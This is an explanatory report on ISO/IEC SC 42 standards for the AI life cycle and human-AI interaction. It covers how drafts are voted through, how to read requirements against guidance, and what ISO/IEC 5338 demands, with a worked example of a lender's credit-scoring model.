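# ISO/IEC standards for the AI life cycle and for human-AI interaction: content, status and legal role

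## How ISO and IEC make AI standards, and which ones exist

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are non-governmental bodies, both based in Geneva, that publish voluntary technical standards. IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and ISO covers most other fields. Since 2017 they have run a joint subcommittee on artificial intelligence (AI). Some of its documents describe the life cycle of an AI system, from first idea to retirement, and what an organisation does at each stage. Others concern human-AI interaction, which covers how people monitor a system, intervene in it, understand its results and work alongside it.

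ISO/IEC standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a purchaser's terms make them binding. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, relies mostly on separate European standards. To judge what an ISO/IEC document requires, a reader needs to know its stage of development, what type of document it is, and whether its sentences state requirements or give advice.

### Who writes the standards

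ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country, such as DIN in Germany and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) in the United States. IEC has a parallel network of national committees. Computing belongs to both organisations' fields, so in 1987 they formed a joint technical committee on information technology, ISO/IEC JTC 1, which divides its work among subcommittees. Subcommittee 42 (SC 42) handles AI. According to ISO, it was created in 2017, ANSI is its secretariat, and Wael Diab is its chair until the end of 2027. SC 42 runs JTC 1's own programme of AI standards and advises other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications. Those committees remain responsible for their own sectors, so a standard on AI in a medical device or a road vehicle may come from outside SC 42.

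National bodies nominate experts, who write the drafts in working groups. The national bodies then vote on the drafts, with one vote per country. More than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts took part in SC 42's seventeenth plenary meeting, in Singapore in April 2026, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). Organisations with liaison status can read documents and contribute, but cannot vote. They include the European Commission, the OECD, UNESCO, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. The European Parliament has a narrower liaison, with a single working group.

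Members have equal votes, but much of their influence depends on whether they propose projects and supply the people to lead them. Singapore used the April plenary to advance a document on testing generative AI that builds on its own testing tools. Chinese officials say China has led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to People's Daily Online's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 are foundational standards, in areas including human-computer interaction, and 49 concern particular sectors. The officials gave no breakdown by committee, so the figure does not measure China's share of SC 42's work.

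### From proposal to publication

The ISO/IEC Directives govern the whole procedure. According to ISO's *Directives and Policies* (2026), Part 1 contains the procedures for developing and maintaining a standard, and Part 2 contains the principles for structuring and drafting the text. Part 2 also governs the wording of requirements and advice. SC 42 used to work under Part 1 and separate supplements for ISO, IEC and JTC 1. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) announced a single edition of Part 1 that replaces all of these and has been in force since 5 October 2026.

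ISO tracks each project with a stage code of two pairs of digits. The first pair gives the stage: 10 for proposal, 20 for preparation, 30 for committee, 40 for enquiry, 50 for approval and 60 for publication. The second pair gives the position within the stage. Generally, 00 means that ISO has registered the project at that stage, 20 that the main step (usually a vote or a round of comments) has begun, 60 that it has ended, and 99 that the project may move on. For example, the enquiry vote has begun for a project at 40.20 and ended for one at 40.60. A code of 60.60 marks publication. Codes beginning with 90 mark the periodic review of an existing standard, and 95.99 marks its withdrawal.

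ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight of AI systems, began like any other project, as a new work item proposal. The subcommittee's members vote on whether the work should start, and enough of them must promise experts to carry it out. Once members approve a proposal, the project reaches stage 10.99 and a working group starts to draft. A more recent proposal, SC 42 project 26741, on how to describe an AI system in order to assess it, is at stage 10.60 with a 36-month schedule in the July list of new work items (ISO, 2026).

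For 42105, that group was SC 42's working group on trustworthiness. Its text became a committee draft (CD), which goes to the subcommittee's members for study and comment. That step, stage 30.20, began on 20 December 2024, according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC CD 42105*. The text then became a draft International Standard (DIS), the version on which national bodies formally vote. The enquiry vote opened on 24 November 2025, according to *ISO/IEC DIS 42105*, a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS).

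Many national bodies consult the public before they cast this vote. In Germany, anyone could comment on 42105 until 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025). This is usually an outsider's best chance to influence a standard, because earlier drafts circulate mainly among committee members and later ones are largely closed to technical change.

At least 75% of the member bodies casting a vote must approve a DIS, according to the August issue of *ISO Update* (ISO, 2026). If 40 bodies vote for or against, it takes eleven votes against to block the draft. The Directives have also long required a two-thirds majority among participating members, the countries that have committed to working actively on the subject. Just over a quarter of the voters can block a text, so editors have good reason to choose wording that countries with very different AI laws can accept.

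A DIS that passes may go straight to publication if it needs no technical changes. Otherwise the committee prepares a final draft International Standard (FDIS), and national bodies vote again under the same criteria. By 22 June 2026, ISO's catalogue of SC 42 projects listed 42105 at stage 50.00, registered as an FDIS and awaiting the final vote. ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessment, reached publication (stage 60.60) on 28 May 2025, according to the record in iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025).

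Even late in this process, a draft is not yet a standard. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), the enquiry draft of ISO/IEC 24970, covers the logs that AI systems keep automatically. Its preview shows a warning on the cover that the text may change and that nobody may refer to it as an International Standard before publication. Many companies buy such drafts and prepare for them, but the committee can still rewrite the text after a company claims to meet it.

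### Document types, requirements and advice

SC 42 issues three main types of document. An International Standard (IS) has passed the full approval procedure and has the broadest consensus of the three. A Technical Specification (TS) covers a subject that is still developing, or on which members do not yet agree enough for an International Standard. It needs fewer rounds of approval, and the committee reviews it after a few years to decide whether to keep it, convert it into an International Standard or withdraw it. A Technical Report (TR) provides information, such as a collection of use cases, and contains no requirements.

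Press coverage often confuses these types. IDM described Singapore's project on testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, as a proposed international standard, while ISO's catalogue lists it as a Technical Specification. The document type affects how much agreement the finished text will represent, though a Technical Specification can still contain requirements.

Under Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, drafters use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation, "may" for a permission and "can" for a possibility. For example, a hypothetical clause on human oversight might read "the organisation shall record each occasion on which an operator overrides the system". An organisation without such records would not conform. If the clause used "should" instead, the organisation could conform without them.

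Unlike "shall" in a statute, "shall" in a standard binds only those who choose to conform to the standard or are required to. A customer can also make a recommendation compulsory for a supplier by writing it into their contract, although it remains advice in the standard.

The document type therefore does not show whether an organisation can conform to a document, because an International Standard can consist entirely of guidance. For example, ISO (2025) labels ISO/IEC 42005 an International Standard and describes it as guidance for organisations that assess how AI systems may affect individuals, groups and society. An organisation can use its method, adapt it or leave parts out, and truthfully say that it drew on 42005, but an auditor has no requirements to check the organisation against.

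A standard's title does not always show whether it contains requirements or guidance. ISO/IEC 42006 has "requirements" in its title and 42105 has "guidance", but the title of 42005 has neither word. The scope clause near the front of each document is a better guide, and ISO usually shows it for free, whereas the full text of 42005 costs 181 Swiss francs. Many standards contain both requirements and guidance. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, provides both for AI management systems (the policies, roles and reviews by which an organisation directs its AI work), according to the OECD's entry for *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system (ISO/IEC 42001)* (2026).

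### Conformity, certification and legal compliance

Conformity means that a product, process or organisation meets the requirements of a standard. An organisation can check this itself and declare the result. In certification, an independent body audits the organisation and issues a certificate if it is satisfied with the evidence. Commercial and public certification bodies issue these certificates, not ISO or IEC. National accreditation bodies check the competence of many certification bodies. For AI management systems, 42001 sets the requirements for organisations, and 42006 sets those for the bodies that audit and certify them.

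An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests that an organisation manages its AI work as the standard requires, but only within the departments and activities it names. It does not certify that any particular AI system is accurate, safe or lawful.

Legal compliance is separate from conformity with a standard, because regulators and courts give a standard only the weight that the law allows. If a bank with a 42001 certificate uses a credit-scoring system that discriminates unlawfully, the certificate might help to show that the bank took care, but the discrimination is still unlawful. A company can also meet every legal duty without using an ISO standard.

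The presumption of conformity is one formal link between standards and EU law. It applies to a harmonised standard once the European Commission has cited that standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Irish edition of the European version of 42001 went on sale in 2026, and the seller's note, Intertek Inform's *I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), tells buyers to check for the citation because only cited standards give the presumption. The "EN" in a standard's number shows that European standards bodies have adopted it, but adoption alone does not give it this legal effect.

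### The shared vocabulary: ISO/IEC 22989

Most SC 42 documents take their basic terms from ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 International Standard on AI concepts and terminology. The more specialised standards also build on its life cycle model and its set of roles.

The life cycle begins with inception, when an organisation decides what problem the system should solve and whether the project is feasible. Design and development follow, and then verification and validation, when testers check that the system meets its specification and suits its intended use. After deployment, the organisation operates and monitors the system. If the system continues to learn in use, the life cycle also includes continuous validation, because earlier test results may no longer apply. During re-evaluation, the organisation checks whether the objectives and requirements still hold given experience so far, and it can return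 the project to an earlier stage. Retirement ends the cycle. The stages need not run in sequence, and an organisation may repeat some of them many times.

The roles describe what an organisation or person does in relation to an AI system. An AI producer designs, develops, tests and deploys products or services that use AI. An AI provider supplies such products or services, or a platform on which others build them. An AI customer uses them directly or provides them to its own users. The standard also has roles for partners, such as auditors and data suppliers, for the people a system affects, and for the authorities that make and enforce policy.

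One organisation may fill several roles. For example, a laboratory might train a model to rank job applications, a software company might sell the model inside its recruitment package, and a retailer might buy the package. The laboratory is a producer, the software company a provider and the retailer a customer, while the applicants are among the people affected. If the software company retrains the model on its own data, it becomes a producer too.

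These terms do not match those of the EU AI Act, although both sets include "provider". Under the Act, a provider is, broadly, whoever develops a system or has it developed and then places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its authority. A retailer that builds a tool for its own staff can therefore be a provider under the Act without supplying anything to anyone else. A company that translates its duties between the two vocabularies by matching words will get some of them wrong.

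The 2022 text also predates the spread of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. SC 42 is preparing an amendment to cover it, and a matching amendment to ISO/IEC 23053, its framework for systems that use machine learning. In June 2026 both were at stage 40.60, which means the enquiry vote had closed, but neither had been published. A second amendment to 22989 and a separate part on healthcare were at the earlier stage 20.00. Until the first amendment is published, standards that refer to 22989 for their terms will be using definitions written before ChatGPT was released.

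### The documents and their status

The table lists the main SC 42 documents on the AI life cycle and human-AI interaction. Among them, ISO/IEC 5339 gives guidance on developing and applying AI applications, covering their context, the parties involved and their place in the life cycle. ISO/IEC 8183 divides the life of the data behind an AI system into stages, from the original idea through acquisition and preparation to decommissioning.

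The table gives the publication date of finished documents and, for drafts, the stage listed in ISO's catalogue on 22 June 2026. A draft may have entered that stage earlier. The fourth column is based on each document's title or scope.

| Document | Subject | Type | Requirements or guidance | Latest stage and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5338 | Life cycle processes for AI systems | IS | Processes with purposes and outcomes | 60.60, 2023 |
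| ISO/IEC 5339 | AI applications | IS | Guidance | 60.60, 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 8183 | Data life cycle | IS | Framework | 60.60, 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Risk management | IS | Guidance | 60.60, 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management system | IS | Requirements and guidance | 60.60, 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42003 | Implementation of 42001 | IS | Guidance | 20.00, June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Impact assessment | IS | Guidance | 60.60, May 2025 |
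| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that audit and certify AI management systems | IS | Requirements | 60.60, 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 25704 | Assessment of life cycle processes | IS | Assessment model | 10.99, June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability of automated AI systems | TS | Framework | 60.60, 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Human oversight | IS | Guidance | 50.00, June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Transparency | IS | Taxonomy | 60.60, November 2025 |
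| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Explainability and interpretability | TS | Objectives and approaches | 60.60, 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging of events | IS | Requirements and an information model | 50.00, June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 25029 | AI-enhanced nudging (steering people's choices) | IS | Not clear from the title | 40.20, June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 25589 | Human-machine teaming | IS | Framework | 20.00, June 2026 |
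| ISO/IEC 25880 | Human-machine teaming in organisations | IS | Requirements and guidance | 20.00, June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TR 42109 | Use cases of human-machine teaming | TR | Information | 30.60, June 2026 |

Ten of the eighteen documents have been published, seven of them on the life cycle and its management. Only two in that group, 42003 and 25704, are still in preparation, and both support existing standards. Of the nine documents on human-AI interaction, six were still drafts in June 2026, including everything on human-machine teaming. Two of the three published ones are Technical Specifications. The third is 12792, which NISO's *New and Emerging Specs & Standards (December 2025)* (2025) describes as a taxonomy of information elements, meaning a common way to sort what different people may need to know about a system.

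Some of the drafts may have advanced by December 2026, especially 42105 and 24970. On 5 June, Smith (2026) noted in *Two standards, one architecture* that 24970 had just become an FDIS and was not yet final. A vote on an FDIS normally lasts eight weeks, so either text could have been published in the autumn. Neither is in the August list of ISO documents from standard.md (2026), a Moldovan standards site, though the site does not explain how it compiles the list. The four projects at 10.99 or 20.00 had much further to go, and none was among the committee drafts ISO registered in July. The monthly lists in ISO's *International Standards in process* show later votes and publications.

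## ISO/IEC 5338 on the life cycle of an AI system

ISO/IEC 5338 describes 33 life cycle processes for AI systems, from analysing a business problem to disposing of the system and its data. Work on it began in August 2020, and ISO and IEC published it on 20 December 2023, according to AI Standards Hub's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023). India has since adopted the text unchanged, as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024). The standard covers machine learning, in which a model learns from data, and heuristic systems, in which people build their own knowledge into the model as rules, probabilities or explicit calculations.

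Haakman, Cruz and colleagues (2020) interviewed 17 people at the bank ING for *AI Lifecycle Models Need To Be Revised* and found that existing life cycle models left out data collection, feasibility studies, documentation, model monitoring and model risk assessment. ISO/IEC 5338 covers all five in some form and has separate processes for data and for monitoring.

### The older standards underneath

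SC 42 created its life cycle for AI by extending two general engineering standards that ISO and IEC publish jointly with the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 covers systems of any kind, and ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 covers software. Both divide engineering work into processes, such as risk management or verification, and give each process a purpose, outcomes, activities and tasks.

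This choice is practical because a typical AI system combines a model with ordinary source code and databases. A bank that already follows 12207 can keep using it for its website and customer records, and add the material in 5338 for the model. The drawback is that nobody can follow 5338 without the two older standards. Under most of its clauses, the outcomes, activities and tasks in those standards "shall apply", and only a few added paragraphs concern AI.

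*MMSIA*, a method for rating AI developers proposed by Márquez Villalta, Verdugo Lara and colleagues, counts seven generic processes taken unchanged from the older standards, 23 modified processes and three specific to AI. The processes fall into four groups, and the clauses divide as follows.

| Group | Subject | Generic | Modified | AI-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Buying and supplying systems and services | 0 | 2 | 0 |
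| Organisational project-enabling | Staff, infrastructure and other support for projects | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Technical management | Planning, risk, configuration, quality | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Technical | Requirements, data, building, testing, operation, disposal | 4 | 10 | 3 |

The 23 processes labelled "modified" change less than the label suggests. For 19 of them, the clause rules out additional activities and then mostly gives advice worded as "should consider". Two more, acquisition and disposal, "should be extended" to cover data. Only implementation and maintenance clearly add activities under "shall". The clause on configuration management (version control) contradicts itself. It lists activities that the project "shall implement", but the only entry is that an automated return to an earlier model "can be used", and the next paragraph rules out additional activities.

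### What conformity requires

To conform to ISO/IEC 5338, an organisation must implement every process, activity and task in the standard. If one is not relevant to the system, the organisation must justify and document omitting it. For example, a company whose model learns entirely from data may leave out the programming of expert rules if it records why. Lack of time or money would not justify an omission, because the exception covers only what is irrelevant. Organisations do not have to follow the standard's advice or justify leaving it out, so a company can conform without validating its data labelling tools.

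Conformity also depends on two clauses of the older standards, which cover full and tailored conformance. An organisation can claim full conformance by achieving every outcome or by carrying out every task, and it can tailor the processes if it declares what it has changed. The definition of conformity in 5338 mentions only processes, activities and tasks, which leaves some doubt about whether a company conforms if it achieves the outcomes by other means. Anyone who relies on a claim of conformity should therefore ask which route the company took.

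Such claims rarely come with a certificate. *ISO 5338 AI systems standard* (van der Veer, 2024) describes 5338 as mainly a way to structure and improve engineering work, not a standalone basis for certification. Van der Veer is the standard's lead author, and his employer, a software consultancy, sells assessments and coaching based on it.

### Why AI systems need different processes

The standard lists eight characteristics that set AI systems apart, including measurable decay. A model trained to reproduce some desired behaviour can become less accurate as circumstances change, even if nobody modifies it.

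Data drift is a change in P(x), the mix of inputs x that the system receives. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the probability of each correct output y for a given input x. For a lender, data drift occurs when more of its applicants are self-employed, and concept drift occurs when applicants with the same income and debts as before default more often.

Machine learning output is also probabilistic. A payroll program that miscalculates tax has a bug that a programmer can find and fix, but a model that misjudges 8% of cases may be working as its developers expected. Formal tests cannot guarantee that it is correct, so the people who rely on it need to know that it will sometimes be wrong. A third characteristic is reliance on data. A machine learning model gets its behaviour from data rather than direct programming, so flaws in the data become flaws in the model. Heuristic models depend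 in the same way on the knowledge people put into them.

The remaining characteristics are less technical. AI systems can take over fast and complex decisions from people, which makes fairness, security and privacy more pressing. Developers often refine the requirements through a series of prototypes. Staff and users may have little experience of AI, or too much confidence in it. Because an AI system's behaviour emerges from data or rules, people can find it hard to predict or explain.

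Many teams have developed ordinary software in short cycles for decades, so the standard overstates some of these differences when it contrasts AI with traditional applications that have fixed, well-defined requirements. Decay and reliance on data distinguish AI more clearly.

An annex gives some of the evidence behind the changes. SC 42's experts compared thirty older processes with a collection of AI use cases and found AI-specific aspects in seven, though they found no example in the collection for two of these, transition and validation. The main text modifies 23 processes, so much of its advice presumably rests on the experts' own experience.

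### Knowledge acquisition

Knowledge acquisition is meant to supply the knowledge that developers need to create a model. The standard requires the project to define what knowledge it needs, including the subject and how recent the knowledge must be. The project must then find sources, such as publications, data or experts, extract the knowledge through study, analysis, interviews or observation, and manage the results. By the end, the project should have identified and stored the necessary knowledge and be able to trace where it came from.

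In a heuristic system, this knowledge goes into the model itself, while in machine learning it guides the choice of data and the design of the model. For example, if a loan officer explains that seasonal workers earn little in winter, the developers might use a full year of bank statements instead of three months. The knowledge must be traceable, so a reviewer can later find out who gave that advice. The standard has no rule on how many experts to consult or what to do when they disagree.

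### AI data engineering

AI data engineering makes data fit for creating and testing models. ISO/IEC 5338 requires the project to carry out seven activities in this process, but most of the detail within them is advice.

The project begins by acquiring or selecting data. Test data should preferably come from a different source than the training data. The standard gives the example of a model that was trained to recognise wolves but learned to detect snow, because all the training pictures of wolves were taken in winter. Test pictures from the same collection would not have revealed the mistake.

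Labelling means attaching the correct output to each example, such as "cat" or "dog" to a photograph. People usually do this by hand, and their subjective judgements can introduce bias, so they should know the subject and be trained in the labelling tool. The project team also explores the data to understand the problem better, and may find that it needs other data.

The next step is to analyse data quality. There should be enough data, the data should represent what the system will encounter in use, and any bias should be within acceptable limits. Deleting gender or ethnicity from the data often fails to remove bias, because other items can act as proxies for them. For example, a postcode may be a strong indicator of ethnicity. The analysis should also consider poisoning, in which an attacker alters the data to influence the model.

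The project shall document the lineage and provenance of its data. Lineage covers where the data came from, what happened to them and where they moved. Provenance is the record of the people, systems and processes that produced the data. With both, a developer who finds an error in a model can trace it to its source and find every other product that used the same faulty data.

Data preparation includes cleaning, merging and converting the data, and choosing features, the model's inputs. Developers often do this with improvised scripts, which makes the work hard to repeat, so the standard recommends automating the steps, making them reusable and testing them. It also requires the project to protect sensitive data. Ordinary software teams can often test with anonymous data, as van der Veer notes, but engineers who train a model may need real personal records.

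One outcome of the process is that any use of personal information complies with the law. A company whose training data breaches privacy law therefore also fails to achieve this outcome of ISO/IEC 5338.

### Continuous validation

Continuous validation checks whether a model still performs well after deployment. ISO/IEC 22989 reserves it for systems that continue to learn in use. ISO/IEC 5338 extends it to other systems, because the conditions a model operates in can change even if the model does not.

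The project shall monitor the input for data drift by comparing it with the training data. It shall monitor for concept drift by measuring performance on updated test data or by looking for unusual changes in the output. It shall also check other requirements that may change over time, such as speed and fairness, and determine how often to run all these checks. If the project has defined guard rails, it shall apply them, for example by limiting the output to a safe range or switching to a simpler model. The two outcomes are a validation log and the ability to decide whether to retrain the model.

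ISO/IEC 5338 recommends that a system that learns continuously without human involvement automatically return to an earlier version when its results cross defined thresholds. The standard does not require this, although such a system could get worse before anyone notices.

Under the listed activities, a company must look for drift and decide what to do about it. According to the opening paragraph, a machine learning model requires retraining if the deviations are "substantial", but no clause defines that word. A company could therefore log a steady decline for a year, decide each month that it was not substantial, and still claim to conform.

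### Risk management and requirements

The risk management clause adds no activities, but it contains some of the firmest wording outside the AI-specific processes. If an AI system is related to safety, the organisation shall have an audit trail covering matters such as the origin of the data, the risk analysis and the decisions taken. For other systems, the clause only recommends an audit trail. It also says, without mentioning safety, that development of an AI system "shall include an audit strategy", so a lender cannot be sure whether this requirement applies to its credit model and would be wise to write a strategy anyway.

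Most of the other risk material is advice. Organisations should consult ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk management and talk to representative users. When a system makes decisions too quickly for a person to check, developers can set boundaries on its behaviour. The standard's example is a car that does not open its boot at high speed, even if the driver seems to have asked it to.

The clause on system requirements lists what developers should consider when they specify a system, including:

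- how accurate the model must be, by which measure and for what range of inputs;
- how much autonomy the system has, and which decisions a person can take;
- what happens when the system behaves unexpectedly;
- how quickly it must respond;
- what explanations people receive;
- how to measure fairness;
- how to protect privacy and resist attacks, including poisoned data and attempts to copy the model.

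The clause gives the example of a model that can tell a cat from a dog in 90% of daytime photographs that show the whole animal. It also notes that lenders in some countries must explain why they refused credit, a duty that comes from national law. Another item states that the organisation "informs individuals" that they are dealing with an AI system, as the law requires. This item contains neither "shall" nor "should" and adds nothing to the legal duty.

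Under a firmer sentence in the clause on business analysis, an earlier step, the organisation shall consider that privacy law may prevent it from using personal data for a new purpose. A bank that plans to train a loan model on its insurance customers' records would have to consider this before it starts.

### Verification, operation, maintenance and disposal

Verification provides evidence that a system meets its specified requirements. Developers should verify a model statistically, by comparing its output with the correct answers on data they did not use to train it. They use validation data to choose among candidate models and test data to judge the final choice. The separate validation process checks whether the whole system does its intended job in its real setting, and has little to do with "validation data".

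Reviewers can read the rules of a heuristic system to look for errors. This seldom works for the parameters of a machine learning model, even readable ones, because they come from training and do not follow human reasoning. The organisation should still review the code around the model, such as training scripts.

All the AI-specific material on operation is advice too. Organisations should think early in the life cycle about the data the system will receive in use. They should also report and assess every incident, including system failures and data errors. High computing costs or carbon emissions may influence how often they retrain a model, or whether they use machine learning at all.

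ISO/IEC 5338 uses "shall" for three additional maintenance activities: continuous training, assessment of how performance may change in use, and support for model updates. The second and third also appear in the clauses on transition, validation and operation, but only as recommendations ("should"). It is also unclear whether continuous training is mandatory, because the project "shall implement" it under the list of activities, but a later paragraph describes it as something that "can also be applied" in place of occasional retraining. A company that retrains only when necessary could avoid the problem by recording why continuous training is not relevant to its system.

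Disposal should cover the data as well as the system, and should take account of any duty to retain them. Disposing of data can conflict with version control, because an organisation may need the old data to restore an old model. The clause on configuration management recommends keeping old data in some cases, but the AI data engineering process requires the project to retire data "in a timely manner". The organisation has to set a retention period that satisfies both and complies with privacy law.

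### Example: a lender's credit-scoring model

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. A lender wants a model to help it decide on personal loan applications. The model estimates the probability that an applicant will default within twelve months. Software approves applicants below 4%, sends those from 4% to 10% to a loan officer, and declines the rest.

The lender measures accuracy by taking pairs of past borrowers, one who defaulted and one who repaid, and calculating the share of pairs in which the model gives the defaulter the higher risk. Statisticians call this share the area under the curve (AUC). Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The lender requires an AUC of at least 0.75 and a difference of no more than three percentage points between approval rates for women and men.

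The lender has records of 200,000 past loans. It uses 140,000 for training, 30,000 for choosing between candidate models and the most recent 30,000 for the final test. It does not need people to label the data, because the repayment records show who defaulted. The finished model scores 0.78 on the test loans, with a gap of two points between women and men, so the lender releases it.

Each month, the lender checks for data drift with the population stability index, a measure common in credit scoring. For each group of applicants, e is its share of the training data and a is its share of current applications:

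PSI = sum of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

The lender has decided to investigate once the index exceeds 0.25. In the training data, 70% of applicants had permanent jobs, 20% were self-employed and 10% had temporary jobs. By month 20 the shares are 50%, 20% and 30%. Applicants with permanent jobs add 0.067 to the index, the self-employed add nothing and those with temporary jobs add 0.220, for a total of 0.287.

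By then, loans from the first eight months have run for a year. The model's AUC on these loans is 0.72, below the required 0.75. The lender sends all applications from temporary workers to loan officers for the time being and retrains the model with the newer loans. On a fresh set of test loans, the new version scores 0.77 and the old one 0.71. The lender deploys the new version and keeps the old one in case it needs to switch back.

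| Process | What the lender does | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Business or mission analysis | Decides that a model suits the problem and checks whether it may use the data | Reasons for the decision |
| Stakeholder needs and requirements definition | Agrees with managers, loan officers and legal staff on what the system must achieve | Agreed stakeholder requirements |
| System requirements definition | Sets the limits for accuracy, fairness and drift | Requirements specification |
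| Knowledge acquisition | Interviews loan officers about signs of risk | Interview notes with their sources |
| AI data engineering | Selects, checks and prepares 200,000 loans | Data quality report, lineage and provenance |
| Implementation | Trains and tunes candidate models | Account of the modelling process |
| Verification | Tests the chosen model on 30,000 loans | Test report |
| Transition | Installs the model in the loan software | Release record with the model version |
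| Validation | Checks with loan officers that the system does its job in practice | Validation report |
| Continuous validation | Finds an index of 0.287 and an AUC of 0.72 | Validation log and decision to retrain |
| Maintenance | Retrains the model | Change record and new model version |
| Verification and transition, repeated | Compares both versions and deploys the new one | Second test report and release record |
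| Disposal | Later deletes the old version and data it no longer needs | Deletion record |

Only four of these records come directly from outcomes that 5338 adds: the traceable knowledge, the information about the data, the account of the modelling process and the validation log. The others follow from the older standards or the lender's own procedures. The lender can choose their format. According to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia, the current edition of 12207 does not set the name, format or explicit content of such records either, and ISO/IEC/IEEE 15289 identifies what they should contain.

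Even with careful monitoring, the lender learns whether a borrower defaults only after months of repayments, and it never learns whether the applicants it declined would have repaid. If the model wrongly rejects many reliable temporary workers, the lender cannot see this from the model's AUC on approved loans. 5338 has no specific advice on either problem, but it suggests watching for changes in the output, which would give the lender an earlier warning.

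### What the organisation must decide for itself

The lender in the example chose every limit itself. ISO/IEC 5338 sets no minimum accuracy, maximum unfairness or frequency of checks. Figures such as 90% accuracy appear only as illustrations. In one of the annex's use cases, a system that inspects wind turbine blades has to select areas for manual inspection that contain at least 95% of the defects and make up no more than 20% of the blade.

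A lender that set its minimum AUC at 0.55, barely better than guessing, could conform to ISO/IEC 5338 as fully as one that set it at 0.75. A standard that covers both turbines and loans could hardly set the minimum itself, because how much error is acceptable depends on its consequences. Conformity therefore does not show how good a model is, and a customer who wants to know needs to ask for the requirements and test results.

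Organisations also choose their own life cycle, and can run development and operation at the same time. This allows small teams that release software every week to use the same standard as manufacturers of medical devices, who should combine it with IEC 62304, the life cycle standard for their field. It also means that two companies can both follow 5338 and work very differently.

### References that have aged

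ISO/IEC 5338 relies on the 2017 edition of 12207, which is no longer current. ISO published the second edition, *Systems and software engineering — Software life cycle processes* (2026), in April 2026. According to ANSI, it contains technical revisions and cancels and replaces the 2017 edition. 5338 cites the 2017 edition by date, so only that edition applies, and an organisation that claims conformity to 5338 must work from a withdrawn text.

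The practical effect may be small. According to IEEE, the purposes and outcomes of processes in the new 12207 match those in the 2023 edition of 15288, which 5338 also cites and which remains current. A company that already uses the new 12207 could compare the activities and tasks in the two editions and note any differences. In June 2026, ISO listed no revision of 5338 that would update the reference.

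The same rule applies to the pending amendments on generative AI. ISO/IEC 5338 cites 23053 without a date, so the amendment to that standard will apply automatically. It cites the 2022 edition of 22989, so the new terms in that standard's amendment will not become part of 5338 until SC 42 updates the reference.

### Building on another company's model

Many developers now start from a general-purpose model that another company has trained. ISO/IEC 5338 allows separate organisations to own different parts of the life cycle, and several to carry out one process together. It also describes transfer learning, in which a developer further trains an existing model for a slightly different use. But it mentions generative AI only once, as a way to produce descriptions of data, and does not discuss controlling a model through written instructions (prompts).

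Suppose the lender adds a language model from an outside supplier to summarise applicants' bank statements. The lender can still specify how accurate the summaries must be, test them on its own examples and monitor their quality. It can also apply the guidance on risk and incidents without much difficulty.

Other processes fit less well. Continuous validation compares current input with the training data, which the lender has never seen. The lender could compare it with its own test examples instead, but these might not reveal where the model is weak. The lender cannot document the origin of the training data unless the supplier provides that information. It can return to an earlier version of the model only as long as the supplier keeps that version available.

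The conformance clause is of limited help here because it allows an organisation to leave out only what is irrelevant, and the origin of the training data is highly relevant even if the lender cannot discover it. The lender can better address the problem in its contract with the supplier. Under the clause on supply, the supplier should consider agreeing with the customer on sufficient data, on monitoring or intervention during operation, and on the analysis of poor performance. The lender could also ask for notice before the supplier changes or withdraws a version. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get any of these terms from a large AI company.

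The clause on acquisition gives less guidance. It extends the process to buying data, including problems of rights, continuity and acceptance, but gives no specific advice on buying a trained model. Some SC 42 drafts may help. In June 2026, ISO listed a draft Technical Specification on risks in generative AI systems and two early-stage frameworks, one for describing machine learning models and one for adding knowledge to pretrained models.

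### Measuring how well an organisation follows it

ISO/IEC 5338 describes processes but has no method for rating how well an organisation carries them out. SC 42 plans to provide one in ISO/IEC 25704, a process assessment model. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, the project began on 9 May 2025 in a working group that SC 42 shares with SC 7, the subcommittee for software and systems engineering. In June 2026 the project was still at stage 10.99.

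The proposed assessment model will combine the processes in ISO/IEC 5338 with the rating scale in ISO/IEC 33020, according to the British Standards Institution's entry for the proposal, *Artificial Intelligence — Process assessment model for AI system life cycle processes*. A similar document for systems in general, ISO/IEC TS 33060, was published in April 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *Process assessment model for system life cycle processes* (2025).

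The rating scale runs from level 0, for an incomplete process, to level 5, for one that the organisation continually improves through innovation. According to Márquez Villalta and colleagues, assessors interview staff, examine the evidence and rate a set of attributes for each process as not, partially, largely or fully implemented. A process reaches a level if it fully implements all the attributes of the levels below and at least largely implements those of the level itself.

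At level 1, for example, the only attribute is whether the process achieves its purpose. Level 2 adds management of the work and its documents. If the lender's continuous validation fully achieves its purpose, and the lender largely manages the work and the documents, the process is at level 2. If the validation only largely achieves its purpose, the process stays at level 1, however good the documents are.

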